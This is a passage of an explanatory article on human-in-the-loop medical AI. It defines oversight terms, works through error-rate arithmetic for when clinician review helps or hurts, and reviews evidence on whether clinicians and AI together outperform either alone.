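# Human-in-the-loop medical AI and the balance between automation and clinical expertise

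## What does "human in the loop" mean in medicine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software for tasks that used to need a trained professional, such as finding a suspicious spot on a scan, estimating a patient's risk of a disease or drafting a clinical note. Most official guidance places a clinician, meaning any health professional who treats patients or interprets their tests, between the software and the patient. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop".

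In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, opens a chest CT scan on which software has drawn a box around a spot in the left lung and scored how likely it is to be cancer. She thinks the spot looks like an old scar. She can keep, move or delete the box, and nothing enters the patient's record until she signs the report. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, human oversight most often takes this form once the software is in use. BMJ Future Health (2026) discusses a similar dilemma, in which software flags a thyroid nodule against the clinician's view, and reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

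In a 2023 article in *Digital Health*, Emre Sezgın argued that AI's role is to complement doctors rather than replace them. He wrote that a human-in-the-loop approach ensures that AI systems are "guided, communicated, and supervised by human expertise", which maintains safety and quality. "Ensures" is a strong word, since describing who does what doesn't guarantee results. The article's abstract doesn't define the three verbs, and "communicated" is hard to parse because people communicate findings, not systems. He may mean that clinicians exchange information with the software, or that they explain its results to patients. Both happen, so it seems sensible to read the verbs broadly, as three jobs that a person can do around a medical AI system.

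### Guiding, communicating and supervising

People mostly guide the software before it is used on patients. They decide what it is for, which data it learns from and where its use has to stop. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes how radiologists label training images, check the software's outputs and give feedback for the next version. Expert time is scarce, so developers often use active learning, in which an algorithm selects the most uncertain images and the radiologist labels only those.

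Communicating means passing information between the AI, the clinician and the patient. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* gives the example of predictive software that searches stored data, without a physician's involvement, for people at high risk of a disease. Physicians then receive the results, find the people concerned, inform them and discuss what could lower the risk. The physician passes on a prediction that nobody has checked and that she could not reproduce without an unreasonable amount of work. Many people would still call her a human in the loop because she stands between the software and the patient.

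Supervising means checking the software's outputs, overriding the wrong ones and, if necessary, stopping the software. The radiologist who deletes the box around the scar is supervising, and so is a head of department who switches the program off after it misses several tumours.

Researchers use "human in the loop" for several kinds of human involvement. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* is a systematic review of ways to stop AI from presenting invented content as fact, and seven of its studies featured human-in-the-loop methods. In some, health professionals corrected training data or outputs during development. In others, clinicians flagged, corrected or approved AI text before it reached a patient, or finished a first draft written by the software. A doctor who only corrected training data can't catch a wrong answer that the system later gives a patient, so a company could truthfully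 claim a human in the loop even if no clinician checks the answers patients receive.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A second set of terms describes the person's role while the software is running. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes one case that fits "in the loop" and one that fits "on the loop." In the first, software looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, and a physician checks its findings against the patient's reports and a physical examination to weed out false alarms. In the second, software processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials by itself and passes a report to a person only when something in it does not fit, for instance when the side effect may be serious after all.

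The European Commission's expert group on AI defined "human in command" in 2019 as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces this wording. A hospital board that approves the retinal program for adults, bars it for children and reviews the decision every year is in command, even though its members don't examine retinas themselves.

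Now remove the physician's review and let the retinal program tell patients directly to see an eye specialist or to come back in a year. It has become autonomous medical AI, a system whose output takes effect for a patient without a clinician reviewing that case. These categories overlap. If an engineer watches the program's error rate on a dashboard, there is a human on the loop, and the program is still autonomous as far as any single patient is concerned. (Regulators and engineers also grade autonomy in finer levels.)

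Sources define these terms differently. The European group defined human in the loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, which it thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A radiologist who could open every scan but opens none would meet that definition but fail the strict one. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate human in command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety prediction in a trial, which is hard to tell apart from human in the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a systematic review with a core of 134 studies, found no standard terminology in the field. It uses a very broad definition that covers any human input with a practical effect on how people develop, deploy, supervise or govern a system. It also reports a scheme in which a human can be in, on,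 over, under or along the loop, where "under" means that the AI directs the human.

### Sensitivity and specificity

How much the choice of arrangement matters to a patient depends partly on which errors the software makes. A medical test can miss disease or flag a healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. The counts below are invented for illustration and describe a program that reads 1,000 chest scans.

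| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software clears the scan | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The program flags 45 of the 50 patients with cancer, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the 950 patients without cancer, so its specificity is also 90%. But only 45 of the 140 flagged patients, about 32%, have cancer. Patients without cancer outnumber those with it by 19 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false alarms, and a radiologist who supervises the program will spend much of her time dismissing them.

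The two measures also trade off against each other. If the hospital lowers the score at which the program flags a scan, the program might catch 48 of the 50 cancers but also flag 190 healthy patients. Sensitivity would rise to 96% and specificity would fall to 80%. Three more patients would get their diagnosis, but 95 more healthy people would be frightened and might have a needless follow-up. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. People have to decide that long before any radiologist opens a scan, and their decision is a form of guiding.

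### Where the phrase comes from

Lazaros and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and to Norbert Wiener's work in the 1940s and 1950s on letting people observe a machine and respond to what it does. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an early diagram by Sheridan and co-workers, who studied the remote control of machines, that shows the loop as a literal circuit. A sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor or other device that acts on the world, and the sensor detects the change. A human is in the loop when the circuit also includes a distant operator who can watch, take over or reprogram the machine.

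Since then the phrase has had at least three uses, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes by the human's role. In aviation, the human must prevent the automation from causing unintended harm. Writers on aircraft worried early on about whether pilots could do this. Wilson and colleagues cite Billings (1991), who described "management by consent", an approach that requires the pilot's involvement and so preserves some awareness of what the aircraft is doing. They also cite Endsley and Kiris (1995), who discussed how badly operators perform once they are out of the loop. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises actions with grave consequences. In machine learning, the human supplies training material. The standard example is active learning, which dates from the 1990s.

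Medicine has inherited all three meanings. A radiologist who watches for the software's mistakes is in the pilot's position, she gives authorisation when she signs the report, and she is in the loop in the machine-learning sense when she labels scans for a developer. The machine-learning sense is common in technical papers. *ClinSegNet*, a paper on screening tissue samples, discusses human-in-the-loop methods mainly as a way to choose which images experts should label. Catching mistakes requires attention at the moment of care and authorising requires the power to refuse, but a labeller needs neither during a patient's care.

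### "Augmented intelligence"

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for US physicians, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. When the AMA passed its first AI policy, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician", and the association's standing policy, H-480.940, is titled *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care*. In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In these policies, it also opposes substituting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI for a physician's review when a health plan decides what to cover. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes the AMA's human-in-the-loop policy as one that ensures a physician makes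 the final call.

The term "augmented intelligence" describes what AI is intended to do. Researchers have to measure whether a clinician does better with AI than without it, and the same program could help in one clinic and fail to help in another. The AMA also has a stake in the matter because it represents physicians. Its position may still be right, but its choice of term is not evidence for it.

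### Is the phrase too vague to promise anything?

Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor is actively harmful. They quote a typical definition, on which a human in the loop means human input to a decision "at some level", and they regard this as practically meaningless. Their main argument is that people confuse two kinds of loop. Sheridan's circuit is a control loop, where information flows one way and instructions flow back. When a colleague "keeps you in the loop", you receive information but normally aren't expected to act on it. An organisation can therefore imply that someone has control when that person only receives information. They add that a decision system isn't a loop anyway, because its inputs come from many places and the decision does not routinely flow back to them. They concede that systems that keep learning from human feedback do contain a real loop, but say nobody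 designed it for oversight. They call the loose use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

The point about the return path seems weak, because a radiologist who can hold back a report has power over what happens to the patient whether or not the information travels in a circle. The point about confusing information with control is much better, and people who work on medical AI have made similar complaints. Researchers at the University of York warn that if the system is a person's only source of knowledge about a case, human control may be an illusion and the person may simply click "OK". Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a *Lancet* Viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), arguing that the human in the loop functions more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. That claim needs evidence about how clinicians behave, which the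 complaint about vagueness does not require.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data and clinical software, accepts the complaint and tries to define the term more clearly. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describe human in the loop as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and split it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape a tool. The governance loop covers who approves it for use and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers who monitors it afterwards and is responsible for updates. For the clinical loop, at the bedside, AMIA asks who starts the query, who receives and interprets the output, how it appears on the screen, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it.

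A usable definition therefore has to specify who reviews, what they review, when they review it and what power they have. Suppose two hospitals use the same program on the 1,000 scans above, and both can say they have a human in the loop. At one, a radiologist reviews only the 140 flagged scans. She can remove up to 95 false alarms, but the five missed cancers are among the 860 scans she never opens, and for those 860 patients the software is autonomous. At the other, the radiologist reads all 1,000 scans before any report goes out and can overrule the software on each. She has 860 more scans to read, but also a chance to catch the five missed cancers.

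Even the second hospital's arrangement may provide little oversight in practice. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which sets out four conditions for real oversight. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. If the radiologist has only ten seconds per scan, or her employer treats every disagreement with the software as her mistake, she is formally in the loop but the five patients may well go home without a diagnosis.

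## Why would supervision make medical AI safer?

If software misses five cancers in 1,000 scans, a radiologist who reads every scan herself has a chance to catch them. The safety argument for human in the loop is that, over many cases, such checks stop some wrong outputs from reaching patients. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version, in which AI finds statistical patterns in large datasets and clinicians then validate, refine or override its recommendations using context, experience and knowledge of the patient. They say this combination gives better results than either automated AI or clinicians alone. The paper is a narrative review that pools no data, so it is more useful as a statement of the argument than as proof of it.

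### Four premises

A clinician can catch an AI's mistakes only if the two err on different cases. There are good reasons to expect that they do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians that linked burnout and fatigue to self-reported major errors, and research showing that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A large language model (an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language) doesn't get tired, but it may invent a reference, or change its answer when the same clinical facts appear in a different order.

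*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this premise on 2,133 written cases. It compared physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models, all now well behind the best available. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician missed it, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so these figures don't measure how often they would have corrected the models' errors.

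The clinician may also know things about the patient that the software was not given. Software that draws a box around a spot in the left lung has only the scan, while the radiologist also has a referral letter saying that the patient had tuberculosis at 20, which would explain a scar. She doesn't have to be better than the software at reading scans, so this reason for supervision could survive a large improvement in the software. It would be weaker if the hospital bought a version that reads the letter too, though the hospital would find it harder to supply things the patient mentions in the consulting room that nobody writes down.

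Some evidence that supervision makes AI safer comes from outside medicine. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Presumably they drew on other information about the family, since a wrong score looks much like a right one.

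A clinician might also recognise a case unlike the training data. If a program trained on adults' scans receives a child's, it may still produce a confident score. The radiologist can see that the patient is a child and that the score deserves little trust, even if she doesn't know the right answer. She can then order another test or ask a colleague. This premise is slightly in tension with the first one, though, because unusual cases are hard for people as well.

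Finally, supervision prevents harm only if someone catches the error in time. A false alarm harms nobody if the radiologist deletes it before she signs the report, but if she finds it a week later, it may already have led to a biopsy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes human oversight as a "control and safety layer" that ideally prevents bad outcomes. It treats that layer as one part of a larger risk management system, because oversight can't address every risk.

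### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

The best-known general claim of this kind predates today's medical AI. In *A “Fundamental Theorem” of Biomedical Informatics*, Charles Friedman (2009) proposed that a person working with an information resource will be "better" than the same person would be alone. He applied this to health care, research, education and administration. One of his three corollaries is that informatics, the study of how information technology can help health care and research, is more about people than technology.

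This claim about augmentation compares a doctor who has the resource with the same doctor without it, but not with the resource alone. That omission hardly matters for a drug database, which doesn't treat anyone, but it matters a great deal if the resource can make the diagnosis.

Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that the theorem is really a hypothesis, since nobody can deduce or demonstrate it. They also called it too generic to falsify, which seems inconsistent with their remark that it is open to refutation in practice. Still, they have a point whether the theorem is a universal law or a goal. One bad program that makes one doctor perform worse would refute a universal law. Reading the theorem as a goal seems more charitable and more useful, but a goal can't be false, and someone still has to check whether each program meets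 it.

Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) make a stronger claim in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*. They propose that a "learning biomedical ecosystem" that continuously optimises human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone. Friedman's sentence did not assert this complementarity. The claim is also hard to test, because if optimising includes letting the AI work alone wherever it does better, the ecosystem cannot do worse than the AI by definition.

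*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) attributes the stronger claim to the original theorem and says that recent results contradict it, because AI systems alone can beat humans who have access to the same systems on complex reasoning tasks. Such results do count against complementarity, but they don't contradict Friedman's own version, because the doctors may still have done better with the AI than without it.

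### When does supervision beat the AI alone?

Supervision can also do harm, because a clinician who can correct the AI's errors can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should reduce, but the four premises omit them.

Three rates determine whether a supervising clinician helps on balance. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share of those errors that the clinician corrects. The wrongful override rate, o, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong one.

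After her review, a wrong answer can reach the patient in two ways. Either the AI was wrong and she didn't fix it, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases, or the AI was right and she spoiled it, which happens in (1 − e)o. Therefore:

supervised error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

Supervision beats the AI alone when this is smaller than e. Multiplying out the brackets gives e − ed + o − eo < e. Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives o < e(d + o), so the condition is:

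e > o / (d + o)

The figures below are invented. They describe one clinician who, over 10,000 cases, corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 500 | 100 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 270 | 294 |
| Errors after her review | 770 | 394 |
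| Supervised error rate | 7.7% | 3.94% |

The reviewer works the same way with both AIs, but she lowers the weaker one's error rate and nearly doubles the stronger one's. This is because the stronger AI gives her fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to make wrong. Her review breaks even when the AI's error rate is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%.

Suppose that without any AI she errs in 12% of cases. With the weaker AI, which errs in 10% of cases on its own, her error rate falls to 7.7%. This is complementarity, because the two together do better than either alone. With the stronger AI her error rate falls to 3.94%, so she has good reason to feel that the AI helps her, and Friedman's theorem holds. But the stronger AI alone would have erred in only 2% of cases. This is augmentation without complementarity, and a hospital that only compares its doctors with and without the AI would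 not notice that the AI does better alone.

Even if the clinician caught more errors, her supervision might not make the AI safer. If she caught every error but still spoiled 3% of correct outputs, the supervised error rate with the stronger AI would be 2.94%, compared with 2% for the AI alone. If she caught half the errors, she would break even only by spoiling no more than about 1% of correct outputs.

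This is easy to miss if a model has no term for wrongful overrides. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, sets the error rate equal to the nurse's reliance on the AI multiplied by the AI's error rate, plus random noise. Apart from the noise, supervision in this model can never make anything worse, and the safest nurse is one who ignores the AI completely, which could only be true if she made no mistakes of her own.

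### Where the two rates come from

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model for decisions with two possible answers, in which the clinician forms her own view and then sees the AI's. They assume that her errors are independent of the AI's and that she never changes an answer that matches the AI's. She then corrects an AI error only if she had the right answer and kept it, so d is her own accuracy times how often she keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong. She spoils a correct output only if she had the wrong answer and kept it, so o is her own error rate times how often she keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right.

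If the clinician who errs in 12% of cases never listens to the AI, d is 88%, o is 12% and the break-even point is 12%, which is her own error rate. If she always defers to the AI, both rates are zero and her review changes nothing. To do better than either extreme, she has to keep her own answer more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

Clinicians seem to find it difficult to tell good AI advice from bad. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment, dermatologists who had the right answer kept it against wrong advice 86% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time, so they rejected good advice about as often as bad. If a clinician with a 12% error rate responded to advice this way, and her errors were independent of the AI's, her supervision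 would reduce errors only if the AI alone was wrong more than about 12.5% of the time. This is almost the same as the 12% threshold that would apply if she ignored the AI.

The 3% in the worked example may also be too favorable to supervisors. Participants in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) overrode 35.1% of incorrect AI recommendations (d) and adopted 81.6% of correct ones. Because they had only two answers to choose from, they overrode the other 18.4% of correct recommendations (o). At those rates, review would improve an AI's results only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases.

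### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer always replaces it with the right one. This is true when there are only two possible answers, but a diagnosis has many. A doctor can correctly reject "pneumonia" and then wrongly write "heart failure". If the clinician in the example rejects half of the AI's errors but finds the right answer in only four out of five of those cases, the effective d is 40% and the break-even point rises to 7%.

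Comparing the two columns of the table also assumes that d and o stay fixed as the AI improves, which they probably don't. The easy errors may disappear first, leaving the clinician with ones that are harder to spot. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. Missing knowledge explained 19% and 32% of the errors of two weak models but almost none of the errors of the three strongest models, which mostly misread or ignored important clues. A doctor can look up a missing fact but may have to work through the case again to find a misread clue.

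However, o could also fall, because a clinician who learns that the AI is nearly always right may override it less. Suppose that with the 2% AI her correction rate drops to 30% but her wrongful override rate drops to 0.5%. The supervised error rate is then 1.89%, so she still helps a little. The formula therefore doesn't prove that a very accurate AI is better left alone, although an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Medical Economics reported on, predicts that human correction is likely to make such systems worse. We need to measure both rates to settle the question.

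### Shared errors

The correction rate depends heavily on whether the clinician and the model err on different cases. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The model is then wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the unaided clinician is right in 80% of those. That is roughly a ceiling on d, unless seeing the model's wrong answer helps the clinician find the right one. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases and the ceiling would be 90.5%.

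In practice, the ceiling can be much lower. Zöller and colleagues found that the cases AI models missed were also harder for physicians, who named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in at most 38% of those a given model missed. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten datasets, four of them medical. Where one person had correctly disagreed with an AI, a second person who had seen neither answer gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time.

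In the worked example, the clinician errs in 12% of cases. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she knows the right answer in 88% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and a d of 50% means that she acts on that knowledge a little over half the time. The AI errs in 10% of cases. If she would have made half of those errors herself, but is just as willing to override the AI when she disagrees, d falls to about 28%. Her wrongful override rate also falls, to about 1.9%, because more of her mistakes coincide with the AI's and fewer occur in cases the AI gets right. The supervised error rate is then 8.9% instead of 7.7%, so shared errors remove about half of the benefit of supervision.

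Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everybody. In breast screening, for example, lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

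In Zöller and colleagues' cases, AI models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors, which favours a human checker over a second AI. But human readers share errors too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, majority votes among people without AI raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, the votes would have raised it to 75.6%.

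Errors that start out independent can also become shared once one party sees the other's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's two leading answers to questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose where the model was right and did not meaningfully improve where it was wrong. A clinician's answer can also influence the model's. Amoei and colleagues report a trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

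They also want hospitals to measure shared errors before adopting a tool, and to reject it if clinician and model are wrong together more than, say, 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. This seems sensible but expensive, because the audits would have to be large. They calculate that even a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

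### Unequal harms and the clinician's time

So far every error has counted the same, which is clearly wrong in medicine. Let C be the average harm that a correction prevents, W the average harm that a wrongful override causes, and t the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units. Supervision is then worthwhile when edC > (1 − e)oW + t, or:

e > (oW + t) / (dC + oW)

Suppose the clinician's corrections mostly catch cancers the AI missed, her wrongful overrides mostly cause needless follow-up scans, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless scan. If we ignore the value of her time, the break-even error rate drops from 5.7% to about 0.6%. She should then supervise even the 2% AI, although she nearly doubles its errors. If instead she mostly removes false alarms and occasionally dismisses a real cancer, the weights are reversed and the break-even rate rises to 37.5%. The total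 number of errors can therefore be a poor guide to whether supervision makes patients safer.

If each review takes three minutes, she spends an hour for every error she corrects in the 10% AI and five hours for every one in the 2% AI. In the favourable case above, reviewing the 2% AI is worthwhile only if the time for about 14 reviews costs less than one needless follow-up. Keeping judgements independent can take even more time. Berger and colleagues favour a design in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles disagreements. This design needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

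Disagreeing with the AI is also more work than agreeing. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes what it takes to override the software's alarm about a thyroid nodule. The doctor has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify the decision not to do a biopsy. A busy doctor might reasonably accept the alarm, and that lowers d without any failure of judgement. (The formula also leaves out reasons for human control that have little to do with error rates, such as accountability and patients' values.)

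An average error rate can also hide the cases in which supervision is most useful. Suppose the 2% AI is wrong for 1% of adults and 11% of children, and one patient in ten is a child. The clinician from the first example, with d at 50% and o at 3%, would raise the error rate for adults to about 3.5% and lower the rate for children to about 8.2%. If she reviewed everyone, the overall rate would be 3.94%, as before. If she reviewed only the children, it would be about 1.7%, which is lower than the AI's 2% alone. To do this, the hospital would need to know in advance that the AI makes more errors on children, and it may not know this about other groups of patients.

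## Do clinicians and AI together do better than either alone?

The error formula gives the conditions under which a supervising clinician helps, but only experiments can show whether clinicians meet them. A complete experiment has three arms: clinicians alone, the AI alone, and clinicians working with the AI. Researchers test for augmentation by comparing clinicians with and without the AI. To test for complementarity, they must also compare the pair with the AI alone.

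*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did different tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews improved more with the AI's help, from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone would have done better than the pair.

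As with the 2% AI in the worked example, a hospital that only compares its doctors with and without a program can't tell whether the program would do better alone. A study without an AI-alone arm therefore can't show complementarity, however much the doctors improve. If a study leaves out the combined arm, it can show that the AI beats doctors, but not what happens when a doctor uses the AI.

The right comparison depends on what someone has to decide. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital only needs to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it. But anyone who defends that law by arguing that doctors make the AI more accurate also needs to know how accurate the AI is alone.

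### Experiments from many fields

Vaccaro and colleagues selected 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing paid online tasks, so this is evidence about people and AI in general. It is still relevant to medical supervision, because in more than 95% of the human-AI systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

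The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the authors converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size:

g = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning described below, the researchers expected it to be about 16 points on a 100-point scale, so a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of roughly 8 points.

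On average in these experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, which is augmentation. The g was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), or about 10 points on that scale. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, so there was no complementarity. The g for that comparison was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), a loss of nearly 4 points.

The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters a great deal for medicine. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66), but when the AI alone was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the bird and hotel review results.

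A small part of the average loss may come from the method. Suppose that people and an AI are equally good, and that researchers estimate each average independently from 25 results. One will look better by chance, and its estimate will exceed its true level by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. A pair exactly as good as either alone would then appear to do worse. This effect could explain some of the −0.23, but it is much too small to explain the −0.54.

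The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27, −0.44 to −0.10). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive but uncertain (0.19, −0.09 to 0.48). Diagnosing a scan resembles choosing between options, and drafting a letter to a patient resembles creating something, so a hospital could reasonably expect different results from the two. However, the effects varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular program.

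Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, systems such as large language models that produce text or images. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall shrank to −0.20 when they excluded experiments they had flagged as outliers.

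Only 54 of the 451 experiments (12%) tested the AI alone, so the other 397 couldn't have shown that clinicians and AI together do better than either alone. The 54 may also be unusual, since researchers might be more likely to test an AI alone if they expect it to do well.

This newer analysis also calls for some caution because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from a different family, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. It would also be surprising if extraction errors had reproduced the 2024 pattern by accident. The paper gives no separate estimate for medicine.

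In the 2026 analysis, complementarity was greater when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both did all of it, so dividing the work might help. The earlier analysis could hardly test this, because only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The 2026 result could be due to chance, since it was one of many such comparisons made without correcting for their number. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

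### Pooled evidence from medicine

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair "rarely achieves full complementarity". It also found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they made an initial judgement first.

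That finding seems to conflict with the advice from Amoei and colleagues that clinicians should record their own view before they see the AI's, but both could be right. If the AI is better than the clinician, showing her everything at once could raise her accuracy by making her follow the AI more often, even if she catches fewer of its mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, likewise reports that experienced clinicians may gain less, although the studies disagreed. But the clinicians who gain most from AI are not necessarily the best at supervising it. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 85% of cases, and its help raises a junior doctor's accuracy from 65% to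 78% and a senior doctor's from 88% to 91%. The junior gains more, but is still less accurate than the AI alone, and only the senior using the AI is more accurate than the AI alone.

For language models in particular, there is surprisingly little to pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Their main results were:

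| Outcome | Studies pooled | Effect of adding the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely to be right | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The interval for accuracy is so wide that it is almost useless. At one end, clinicians with the model would be right about a twelfth as often as those without it. The other end is possible only if unaided clinicians are right in at most 3% of cases. The improvement in the combined score is more believable, but Wang and colleagues' prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

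Documentation reportedly improved in quality but had factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, which suggests that a well-written note is not necessarily correct. These rates don't show that the model made the notes less accurate, because notes that doctors write by themselves also contain errors. In the studies with three arms, clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

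### Three-arm trials with GPT-4 and PaLM 2

The best-known of these trials used GPT-4, a model released in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, which other clinicians had adapted from real patients. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as reference works and web searches, and half could also use GPT-4.

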